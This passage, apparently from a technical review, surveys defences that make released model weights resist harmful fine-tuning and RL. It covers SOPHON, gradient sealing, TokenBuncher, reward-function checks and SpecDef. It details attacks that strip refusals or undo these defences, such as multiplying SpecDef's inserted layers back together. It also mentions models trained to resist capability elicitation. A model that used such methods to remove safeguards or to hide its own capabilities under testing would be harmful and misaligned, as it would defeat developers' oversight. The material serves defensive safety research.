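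Raising the attacker's error this way fails with an ordinary loss function. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, $-\log \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The gradient with respect to that class's score is $\hat{y} - 1$. Its size is 0.1 at $\hat{y} = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $\hat{y} = 0.01$, so in normal training it shrinks as the model improves. Maximizing the loss instead makes the gradient grow as the model gets worse, and the loss has no maximum to converge to. In Deng and colleagues' failed runs, the loss fluctuated or became NaN (not a number).

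SOPHON instead uses losses that a developer can minimise. One is $-\log(1 - \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Its gradient for that class is $\hat{y}$, which shrinks as the correct answer becomes less likely. Another trains the classifier to give all $C$ classes equal probability, and its gradient for class $i$, $\hat{y}_i - 1/C$, reaches zero when the probabilities are equal. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the restricted loss trains the model to predict zero instead of the noise. The researchers used the two classifier losses more than 200 times without instability.

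The choice between the classifier losses would matter for agents too. The equal-probability loss ignores labels and blocks every classification of the restricted inputs. The other loss uses labels, so a developer could block guessing a person's race from a photograph without blocking other uses of the same photograph. The developer of a question-answering tool would want similar precision, so that the model could explain an error message but would fail to learn which command to run next.

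### Results on images

In the main test, Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of photos, and tried to prevent it from learning to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They then tested the restriction by fine-tuning all the weights for 20 passes over the data, or 5,000 steps. Random guessing would score 10%.

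| Starting point | Original task | Restricted task, before | Restricted task, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | – | 62.7% |
| Ordinary pretrained model | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

An attacker would have done much better starting from random weights than from the SOPHON model. Results were similar for four other architectures, which reached at most 18.0% after fine-tuning.

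The researchers also tried to stop a diffusion model from learning to generate faces. During the attack, its error on faces fell from 0.990 to 0.750 after 15 passes and 0.705 after 20, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The error was still falling when the attack ended.

A longer attack on the classifier succeeded. The attack in the table used a simple optimizer called Momentum. Adam and Adadelta, which adapt the learning rate for each weight, were making progress near the end of the 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues ran them for 30 more. Accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, 10 to 13 points higher than training from scratch. The attacker needed 40 to 50 passes, about ten times as many as training from scratch. Deng and colleagues count this as a partial success for the attacker. The result is a concern for protecting language models, because people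 usually fine-tune them with a version of Adam.

Training from scratch is also a much lower threshold for a small image classifier, which needs only three or four passes over a small dataset, than for a large language model, which costs millions of dollars to train. A defence that made Shen and colleagues' $2,000 agent ten times as expensive would raise its cost to $20,000, still far below what Deng and colleagues' definition of non-fine-tunable requires.

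### Other people's attacks on SOPHON

Hong and colleagues built their own SOPHON model and attacked it. They used VGG-13, an older architecture, and two image datasets with the same classes, CIFAR and STL, one as the original domain and the other as the restricted domain. SOPHON reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 24.8% in the restricted domain, but also from 88.2% to 69.5% in the original domain.

Fine-tuning all the weights on a tenth of the restricted training data raised accuracy on the restricted domain to 72.9% and left accuracy on the original domain at 68.0%. The defence failed completely, although the classes shared by the two domains probably made them harder to separate than those in Deng and colleagues' tests.

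An attack called TransNTL needs no restricted data. It trains the model on slightly distorted pictures from the original domain until the model treats them like the clean ones. This raised accuracy on the restricted domain to 60.1% and restored accuracy on the original domain to 83.8%. Another attack used restricted pictures without labels and reached 56.7% accuracy on the restricted domain. Hong and colleagues conclude that SOPHON takes a lot of training and may still fail against fine-tuning it has not simulated.

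TransNTL resembles the attack in which Łucki and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge by training on harmless biology. To build an agent, an attacker might train a protected model on ordinary coding conversations until the barrier failed, and then on agent trajectories. It is uncertain how well this would work, because answering questions and running a long task have less in common than two collections of pictures of the same animals.

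### Carrying the idea over to language models

Deng and colleagues did not test SOPHON on language models. They tested it against LoRA fine-tuning only in preliminary experiments on an image classifier, where the defence still worked.

Later researchers tried to give a model weights from which unwanted learning is slow. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, gave a theory of this for linear models and tested it on deep networks. BECON, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, applies the theory to language models and adds a penalty on the size of the harmful gradient. The released weights then sit on a plateau where a training step achieves little. This delays an attacker, but longer training can still move the model off the plateau. On Llama-2-7B, 1.0% of answers were harmful after five passes of harmful training,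 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes hindering all unauthorised fine-tuning, whatever the domain.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is the closest test of keeping a language model from learning what it doesn't already know. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on text from which they had removed medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Deng and colleagues found this same backwards training unstable, but it worked here, probably because so much ordinary training surrounded each backwards step.

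Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the data. The largest protected model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million when they had only removed the documents. The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times as many tokens for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. On medical questions, the protected model still did worse than the filtered one after roughly 16 million tokens.

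But 2.09 million tokens is about half of what the earlier cost estimate assumed for a single RL update, so the extra work would be minor for someone willing to train an agent. The method also requires control of pretraining, and documents about medicine are easier to recognise than documents related to agency.

### Sealing the gates

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrospective unlearning, which removes what a model knows, from preemptive unlearning, which prevents it from learning something later. The researchers, who are not the team that developed RMU, argue that suppressing a model's answers does little to prevent later learning, and they give a tiny network as an example.

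Suppose the forbidden output is $w \cdot a$, where $a$ is an internal activation and $w$ is a weight. Setting $w = 0$ makes the output zero whatever $a$ is, so a network with $a = 1$ and one with $a = 0.1$ give the same output before an attack. An attacker who wants an output of 1 then takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, which changes the weight to $\eta a$ and the output to $\eta a^2$. The output rises by $\eta$ in the first network but by only $0.01\eta$ in the second.

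Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) aims to make the second kind of network. It works on gates, of which each layer of a Llama or Qwen model has thousands. A gate takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, $u = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}$, and applies the function $\phi(u) = u/(1 + e^{-u})$. The result then multiplies a parallel signal. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the gate's weights is

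$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = c\,\phi'(u)\,\mathbf{h},$$

where $c$ collects the parallel signal and everything later in the network. If $u$ is very negative, $\phi'(u)$ is almost zero and the gate's weights barely move. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.05 at $u = -4$ and about −0.001 at $u = -9$.

The method has three stages:

1. **Expose.** Fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material.
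2. **Localize.** Run the copy and the original on the same text, find the gates whose inputs $u$ rose during fine-tuning, and select the strongest few per cent in a handful of layers.
3. **Seal.** Discard the copy, go back to the original weights, and train them to push the selected gates below a negative threshold $\tau$ on the forbidden material.

The seal loss averages $\max(0, u - \tau)^2$ over the selected gates and the forbidden text, so a gate below the threshold $\tau$ adds nothing to it. Two further terms lower the probability of forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability. GSU needs far less compute than SOPHON or TAR because it never simulates an attack on the sealed model.

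In an early experiment, Li and colleagues ranked the gates in Qwen3.5-2B and then blocked all learning through the top 10% in each layer during an attack, while keeping the overall size of each update the same. This reduced the attacker's gain by 24%. Blocking random gates reduced it by less, which supports the choice of gates, but about three-quarters of the gain remained because the model could still learn through other routes.

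### What GSU prevented and what it did not

The main test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes (130 updates) on 200 questions about 20 authors the models had never seen. The defender had either the same questions or 200 different ones about the same authors. The score is the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake, so lower is better for the defender. The table gives the highest score reached while the model kept at least 90% of its ordinary quality, then the score after five passes regardless of quality.

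| Model | Highest, undefended | Highest, GSU with different data | Highest, GSU with same data | Fifth pass, undefended → GSU with different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.08 | 27.87 | 20.52 | 16.33 → 12.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.75 | 3.77 | 2.49 | 19.41 → 19.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.68 | 86.17 | 2.64 | 19.63 → 18.03 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.84 | 5.03 | 3.95 | 6.69 → 4.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.12 | 59.40 | 30.70 | 26.36 → 21.81 |
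| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.53 | 98.39 | 96.11 | 90.92 → 92.85 |

The defence worked most clearly on Llama-3.2-1B. On Qwen3.5-9B, the defence with different data did not help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score rose by more than 30 points, and it also rose with seven of the eight rival methods. The quality limit may explain this, because a model that stays usable for longer under attack has more chances to reach a high score.

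The same limit makes GSU look better than it is on Llama-3.2-3B, where its drop to 3.77 appears to be the best result in the table. By the fifth pass, the protected model had learned as much as the undefended one, but that result did not count because the model's ordinary quality had fallen below 90%. An attacker who wants an agent for one kind of work may not care about such a loss if the skills the agent uses survive.

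GSU also lowered hazardous-biology scores on Zephyr-7B, which already had the knowledge. After 125 updates of retraining, the GSU model scored 34.1% and the undefended model scored 65.4%. But RMU scored 34.8% under the same attack. Rosati and colleagues broke RMU on another model with 40 updates at a slightly higher learning rate, so the 125-update attack was probably too weak to show a difference between the methods.

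All the attacks used SFT, and each result comes from a single run. The researchers chose GSU's settings for their follow-up analyses based on scores under attack, which a developer facing an unknown attacker could not do. Those analyses used Qwen3.5-2B, which hardly learned the material even without a defence. Its score rose from 6.0 to 6.9 during the attack. The GSU version gained more, rising from 3.4 to 5.4, and ended lower because it started lower.

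Measurements inside that model help explain the weak effect. Sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 23% on the attacker's questions, far short of closing them. Only 3.3% of the readings there were below the threshold of −4. After the attack, about 70% of the reduction had disappeared. The chain-rule argument covers only a gate's own weights, but $u$ also depends on the incoming activations $\mathbf{h}$. Training can change $\mathbf{h}$ through earlier layers and so reopen a gate without changing its weights.

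Three protected models could still learn from harmless data. After two passes over economics texts, they predicted such texts almost as well as their undefended counterparts. On Qwen3.5-2B, some of the protection remained after this training. A later attack brought the score to 5.1, compared with 6.5 without GSU.

### Finding a stand-in for agency

SOPHON and GSU both need a sample of what the attacker will teach. In the TOFU test on Qwen3.5-9B, the fifth-pass score was 45.1 when the defender used the same questions as the attacker, and 92.9 when the defender used different questions about the same 20 authors. Two agentic tasks can have far less in common than two questions about one author. A sample of agentic behavior would therefore need to cover many kinds of task, tool and format, but Shen and colleagues' published trajectories cover only coding.

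A developer could try to separate acting from understanding. The forbidden sample would be trajectories, and the sample to preserve would be conversations in which a user asks what went wrong with the same code and error messages. The developer would then seal the gates that rise on the trajectories but not in the conversations. Few gates may fit that description. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed the probability of individual actions only slightly, so the throwaway copy might show small shifts in many gates, with no obvious group to seal.

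Sealing also directly reduces the product's capabilities. When $u$ is very negative, $\phi(u)$ and its slope are both close to zero, so the gate contributes almost nothing to the model's answer. If the model needs a gate to read a stack trace, closing it to an attacker also closes it to a user who submits the same text. This conflict does not arise in TOFU because nothing else depends on its facts about invented people.

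RL by itself would not get around a closed gate, because its gradient passes through $\phi'(u)$ just as the SFT gradient does. But during RL the model reaches situations created by its own actions, such as a half-finished repair after three mistakes, and a gate sealed on recorded trajectories may be open in those situations.

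## A defence built against reinforcement learning: TokenBuncher

Most of the defences described so far are designed to resist SFT, but an attacker can also remove refusals with RL. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of attack and introduces a defence against RL. The defence lowers the model's entropy, the variety in its possible outputs, on harmful requests.

### RL as an attack

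In the RL attack, the model received 4,000 harmful queries without answers. It wrote four answers to each query, a second model scored how harmful they were, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the SFT attack, the model trained on ready-made harmful answers for about the same computing time.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmful scores are the percentages of answers that a classifier judged unsafe on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests. The last column gives accuracy on WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues reworded so that the asker states a malicious purpose.

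| Attack | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Malicious WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| SFT, rate $10^{-6}$ | 22.8% | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| SFT, rate $10^{-5}$ | 38.3% | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| SFT, rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 44.0% | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| RL | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

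RL produced the most harmful model and left its mathematical ability almost unchanged. SFT attacks were either mild or badly damaged the model. A likely reason is that SFT makes the model imitate the answers in the dataset, however poor, whereas RL strengthens answers the model wrote itself.

If so, the damage from SFT depends on the examples. Golubev et al. and Song et al. fine-tuned their models on successful trajectories and the models improved, so SFT does not generally make agents worse. RL appeals to someone building an agent mainly because it needs no examples.

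The attack on the 7-billion-parameter model took 100 steps and 1.67 hours of processor time. Four defences designed against SFT (RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM) stopped protecting the model within 50 steps. Feng and colleagues argue that this happens because SFT moves a model towards fixed answers along a path that a developer can simulate, while the path of an RL run depends on which responses the model happens to generate. They built the defended models using each method's default settings, so better-tuned versions might last longer.

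One earlier defence did target RL. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) trained models to refuse in as few words as possible, which leaves little difference between refusals for an attacker to reward. On a 10-point scale, the models' harmfulness stayed at or below 2 over 200 RL steps, while ordinary models reached 7 to 9 within 50. The tests covered single requests about biochemical hazards and cybercrime, but no agentic tasks.

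### Why RL needs variety

GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same task. Suppose four answers to a harmful query earn rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the first answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely. If all four earn 0.1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the query.

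However, RL can learn from very small differences in reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give the same advantages as before. A model that refuses every time can therefore still provide a training signal if its refusals vary and the scorer slightly prefers some of them. A stronger defence makes the attempts themselves nearly identical.

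Feng and colleagues support this with a bound on the policy gradient, the direction in which RL moves the weights:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)}.$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's responses to the attacker's queries. The constant $C$ depends on the largest possible reward, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and how strongly the weights affect the model's output scores.

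The proof starts with a model that chooses option $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$. Rewarding option $y$ pushes the output scores in the direction $\mathbf{e}_y - \pi$, where $\mathbf{e}_y$ is a list with 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere. If the model almost always chooses $y$, $\pi$ is almost equal to $\mathbf{e}_y$, so the push is close to zero. The average squared length of the push is $1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2$, which never exceeds the entropy. Multiplying by the largest reward and by the effect of the weights on the scores gives the bound.

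With two equally likely options, the entropy is 0.69 and the bound is $0.83C$. If the model chooses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.056 and the bound to $0.24C$. Because of the square root, reducing entropy a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold.

The bound also limits only the gradient, not how far the weights move. AdamW, the optimizer in these attacks, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient can still move the weights far. The mathematics explains why low entropy hinders RL but does not predict how many training steps a defence will last.

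### Training the variety away

Feng and colleagues first tried to minimise entropy directly on a sample of harmful queries. After an RL attack, this model's harmful score on StrongREJECT was 42.5%, compared with 78.6% for the undefended model. Entropy had fallen on the developer's queries but not on all of the attacker's, and RL could amplify the few answers that earned high rewards.

TokenBuncher therefore uses RL for the defence as well. The model writes four answers $y$ to each harmful query $q$, and each answer earns the reward

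$$R(q, y) = -\bar{H}(y \mid q),$$

where $\bar{H}(y \mid q)$ is now the average entropy per token along that answer. The more predictable the answer, the higher the reward. On harmless queries, the reward instead penalises any departure from the original model. Training takes 200 steps and draws on 10,000 harmful queries and 800 harmless ones. Since the model trains on its own attempts, it comes across unusual answers that the direct method misses.

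This reward depends only on how predictable an answer is, not on its content. The method relies on a model that already refuses most harmful requests, and it makes those refusals rigid. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, refuses less reliably. With the defence, its harmful score on HarmBench was 12.5% before the RL attack and 11.5% after. Without the defence, the score rose from 24.8% to 46.0%. The defence prevented any increase but seems to have made some harmful answers rigid along with the refusals.

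Low entropy alone leaves another weakness. When the first token of a refusal has a probability close to 1, the other tokens still keep their ranking, so the first token of a harmful answer may be the second most likely. An attacker who lowers the refusal's probability then makes the harmful answer more likely.

The second part, called Token Noiser, scrambles that order. It trains the model towards a target in which the refusal's token has a probability of 0.99 and all the other tokens share the remaining 0.01 at random. The random shares change at every step, so on average no other token is ahead. If an attacker later moves probability away from the refusal, much of it goes to meaningless tokens and the text turns to gibberish. Training only lowers entropy for the first 25 steps, then alternates between lowering entropy and applying Token Noiser.

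### Results after attack

The next table compares the defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mathematics scores were measured before the attack and show how much each defence weakened the model for ordinary users. The other columns show the same model after an attack with GRPO.

| Defence | Mathematics (GSM8K), before attack | HarmBench, after | StrongREJECT, after | Malicious WMDP questions, after |
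|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| RepNoise | 77.0% | 48.5% | 75.4% | 62.3% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 34.5% | 68.7% | 53.4% |
| Booster | 69.0% | 38.3% | 57.2% | 38.5% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 42.5% | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 8.0% |

Feng and colleagues repeated the attack on three models with four RL algorithms. They report an average harmful score of 0.28% with TokenBuncher, but their individual results after attack average about 0.6%, with a maximum of 1.9%. The undefended models averaged about 63%. The defence also worked against REINFORCE++, which samples a single answer per query and compares rewards across different queries. A 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

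The protected models remained useful. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with 96.0% of safe requests that sound dangerous, compared with 98.4% for the original. Its scores on a test of creative thinking, which needs varied output, barely changed.

Without the Token Noiser, harmful scores after RL were still only 1.3% and 2.2% on the two collections of harmful requests, but accuracy on the malicious WMDP questions rose to 46.7%, from 8.0% with the noise. Low entropy alone therefore protected the model's refusals but did not stop it from answering dangerous multiple-choice questions. With the noise, the attacked model's mathematics score also fell to 68.8%, so TokenBuncher works partly by blocking learning and partly by damaging the model under attack.

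### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows how TokenBuncher works will try to restore variety to the model's outputs. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, raised the harmful score to at most 3.1%. At the highest temperature, random characters began to appear in the answers. Adding a direct reward for entropy left harmful scores below 2% with the Token Noiser in place, but raised them to 44.8% and 71.9% without it.

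Larger groups did not help the attacker either. With 8 or 16 attempts per query instead of 4, no harmful score exceeded 1.6%. But Feng and colleagues reduced the number of queries in proportion, so every update still used 128 attempts, and an attacker with more computing power could use more. Training for 500 steps left the scores below 2%. None of these variations raised the learning rate, although a higher rate made attacks on RMU and TAR much faster.

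The defence was weakest against unfamiliar queries. When the attacker trained on harmful requests set inside role-play and invented scenarios, the harmful scores reached 13.5% and 14.1%. Adding some of those queries to the defence's own training data lowered the scores to 0.5% or less. A developer can do this only before release, and only for the kinds of query they anticipate.

In the most serious attack, Feng and colleagues first used SFT to train the protected model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 steps, then applied 100 steps of RL at several points along the way. The model became harmful again, but its mathematical ability declined as it did. Adding SEAM's loss to TokenBuncher made the decline steeper, so that a small amount of SFT caused substantial damage.

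It is unclear how much of that damage comes from the defence, because the comparison was with an undefended model attacked by RL alone, without SFT. In the first experiment, SFT at the same learning rate reduced an undefended model's mathematics score from 89.4% to 33.2%, so if an attacker uses poor examples, the model will lose ability with or without TokenBuncher. A fairer comparison would put an undefended model through both SFT and RL.

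The bound doesn't apply to SFT, because SFT doesn't need the model to produce the wanted answer first. If the model gives a token probability $p$, one SFT example raises that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$. The increase is therefore largest for tokens the model would almost never choose, where RL gets no signal.

Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can afford fine-tuning but not a complete post-training run. Their own attacks took between 1 and 2 processor-hours, while they estimate that instruction-tuning a model from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 hours. Agent builders already spend more than this attacker. At $2 per processor-hour, the $2,000 that Shen and colleagues spent on their coding agent would buy 1,000 hours.

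### From harmful requests to agentic tasks

TokenBuncher as it stands would not stop anyone from turning a chatbot into an agent. Feng and colleagues wanted the protected model to remain trainable on harmless tasks, and both RL on GSM8K and SFT on a number puzzle improved it about as fast as they improved the original. Agentic training consists largely of harmless tasks, such as repairing software, so RL would have its usual signal on those tasks.

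The resulting agent might at least keep its refusals. A harmful RL attack still produced scores below 1% after the harmless training on GSM8K and the number puzzle. This durability would be valuable if it held for agents, since Hahm and colleagues found that ordinary models often lose refusals during harmless agentic training. But short mathematics problems test it only weakly, because they don't teach the model to begin its answers by carrying out a task.

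A developer could instead try to lower entropy on the agentic tasks themselves. This would do less damage than TAR's approach, which raises entropy to the maximum and makes the output meaningless. A model that always gives the same explanation of an error message is still useful if the explanation is good. But the developer would have to decide what the model should always do when it receives a list of tools. If it always declines to use them, SFT can teach it to use them, and if it always takes a sensible action, it is already an agent, though RL might struggle to improve it.

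Long attempts are also much harder to make identical. Suppose the model departs from its usual choice once in every 1,000 tokens. A 50-token refusal will come out the same 95% of the time, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens will repeat itself exactly in only about one attempt in 22,000. Entropy adds up across tokens, so at the same entropy per token the longer attempt has 200 times as much in total. If $C$ stays the same, the bound on the gradient is about 14 times looser. Web pages and other tools can add more variety by returning different results each time.

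Variety in the text helps RL only if some attempts earn more than others. With a pass-or-fail reward, that depends on how often the model succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. An update with 128 rollouts, the number Song and colleagues used, would have 16 such groups. About seven updates in eight would contain no success at all, and the model would learn nothing from most of the long rollouts the attacker paid for.

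SFT removes the obstacle at much lower cost. Once one attempt in ten succeeds, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success, so about nine of the 16 groups in each update provide a training signal. Golubev and colleagues ran SFT before RL, and in Qu's toy experiments a hundred worked examples were enough to get RL started.

A developer could therefore run a first test of such a safeguard without any RL, by fine-tuning the protected model on a few hundred trajectories and counting its successes on new tasks. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the rate is already close to one in ten, low entropy at release will not protect the model for long.

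### Whether any safeguard has faced agentic RL

No safeguard designed to make released weights resist training appears to have been tested against agentic RL. TokenBuncher's tests used single answers to harmful requests, and Hossain and colleagues ran no RL attacks. OpenAI came closest when it used RL with tools to train gpt-oss, which had ordinary refusals and filtered biology data. But its researchers removed the refusals first, and neither the refusals nor the data filtering was meant to withstand further training.

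One defence has been tested against agentic RL, but it only works when a company runs the training. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, studied services where the customer supplies the tasks and reward function, and the provider trains the model and keeps it on its own servers. On one commercial service, they raised the harmful score of gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench from 0.25% to 79.2%. They report that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

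Their defence tests the customer's reward function. The provider mixes some deliberately harmful answers into the batch that the customer scores, without revealing which they are, and computes

$$\delta = \bar{r}_{\text{planted}} - \bar{r}_{\text{model}},$$

the difference between the average reward for the planted answers and the average for the model's own. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the reward function probably favours harm, and the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Training then pushes the model away from what the customer wanted.

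Huang and colleagues tested this with small models, mixing harmful requests into agentic tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the defence lowered the harmful score after training from 61.1% to 22.0%, and success at the shopping tasks from 62.0% to 61.1%. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the harmful score fell from 59.4% to 14.5% and task success from 50.1% to 49.1%. The protection varied considerably between runs.

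Those success rates show that the defence protects refusals but, by design, leaves the model free to become a better agent. It would not help a developer who wants to stop a model from being trained into an agent, even on a training service. It does nothing on released weights, because the attacker runs the training and can leave out the planted answers.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible failure of safety testing rather than a safeguard for release. It found that models can be made to resist RL meant to draw out a capability, including in agentic environments, but that SFT quickly restored the suppressed capability.

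## Weights that are hard to train: SpecDef and private masks

A developer who can't say exactly which tasks count as agentic could try to hinder all further training. Unlike SOPHON, this approach doesn't need a sample of the forbidden skill, and it applies to both SFT and RL. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind called SpecDef (Spectral Deformation). It changes the weights without changing the model's outputs. Anyone can use the released model normally, but ordinary training breaks it.

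### Why steepness slows training

Training moves the weights downhill on a loss surface in small steps. How large a step can safely be depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Take a model with only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10^6 u^2 + v^2\right).$$

The curvature is one million in the direction of $u$ and one in the direction of $v$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1 - 10^6\eta$ and $v$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than two millionths, $u$ overshoots the minimum by more each time and the loss grows without bound. Just below that limit, $v$ shrinks by about two millionths of its value per step, so it takes about half a million steps to fall by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). If both curvatures were one, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in a single step.

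Rounding makes training even harder for the attacker. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a very small update may leave a weight unchanged. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$.

A developer can create a steep direction without changing any output. Suppose a model multiplies an input by 1, and the developer replaces this step with multiplication by 1,000 and then by 0.001. Adding 0.001 to the second number now doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original 1 would have increased it by only 0.1%. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature for the second number is $1{,}000^2$, or one million.

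SpecDef does the same with matrices. Any weight matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a large number $\alpha$, which gives $\tilde{\Sigma}$, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

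$$W = \underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{inserted layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top}_{\text{altered layer}}.$$

The developer does this once, before release, and needs no training data. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

### What happened under attack

In their main tests, Rosati and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through ELM. They altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen weight matrices, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on biology questions. A run ended when the score passed 60% or when the model became twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. They call the second outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defence.

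Without SpecDef, the attack passed 60% at all five learning rates, after 26 to 120 updates on average. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run diverged after about 10 to 13 updates, and the average scores stayed near 20%. Before any attack, the altered model's scores on four general tests differed from the original's by at most one point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

Harmful answers were harder to block. With $\alpha$ at 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, an average of 61.7% of answers were still harmful when the runs ended, and some runs never diverged. Every run diverged at every learning rate only when $\alpha$ was one million.

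A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as they don't break the model. At the lowest learning rate, an $\alpha$ of 1,000 shortened the harmful fine-tuning attack from 293 updates to 33, although it damaged the model in at least one run. On gpt-oss-20b, the same multiplier shortened a LoRA attack from 580 updates to 16, while an $\alpha$ of 10,000 made every run diverge.

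Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers that adjust for curvature, which might help on a steep loss surface. Muon did best, averaging 50% on hazardous biology with $\alpha$ at 10,000, but it too diverged in every run at 100,000.

Quantizing the protected model destroyed it at once, because a few bits per weight can't cover such a wide range of values. This closes off one attack, but it is a serious defect in a product because many users need a quantized version. Altering every layer would also roughly double the model's size.

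### The developers' own proof that it can be undone

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can recover $W$ by multiplying each inserted layer by the altered layer next to it. The attacker could also freeze the inserted and altered layers and train all the other weights. Because SpecDef leaves the outputs unchanged for any values of those other weights, it also leaves the curvature among them unchanged.

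A developer might try to disguise the inserted layers. Rosati and colleagues didn't attempt this, because they proved that even a well-hidden version would fail against an informed attacker. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the model's $n$ layers. An attacker can reduce the largest value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers, with the outputs again unchanged. The trick is SpecDef's own, used in the opposite direction. A layer that stretches its input by one million becomes three layers that each stretch it by 100, and each of those is far easier to train.

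The arithmetic favours the attacker. If training still works with singular values up to $r$, the attacker needs

$$k = \frac{\ln M}{\ln r}$$

layers in place of each original one. With $r = 100$, a value of one million calls for three layers and a value of one trillion for six. The developer can square the multiplier at no cost, and the attacker's model only doubles in size.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model, after altering all its layers. To restore training, they had to make the protected model about 4 times larger when $\alpha$ was 100,000, 6 times larger at one million and 10 times larger at ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Shen and colleagues trained a coding agent for $2,000. Tripling that would bring the price to about $6,000, which an attacker would pay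 only if they overlooked the free method of multiplying the layers back together.

### Why the limit reaches beyond SpecDef

The theorem matters more than the defence because it applies to any method that slows training by making the loss surface steeper. Rosati and colleagues argue that the alternatives are poor. A developer could look for weights in a bad local minimum, where every small step makes the loss worse. But such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and a little random noise during training can move the weights out of them. The developer could also move the weights far from any that do the unwanted task well, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have worked badly.

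That leaves curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise it without limit, because the inputs are bounded and the other parts of a network, such as activation functions and normalization, have limited slopes and curvatures. So a defence that relies on extreme curvature must leave large singular values in the matrices, where an attacker can find them and split them up.

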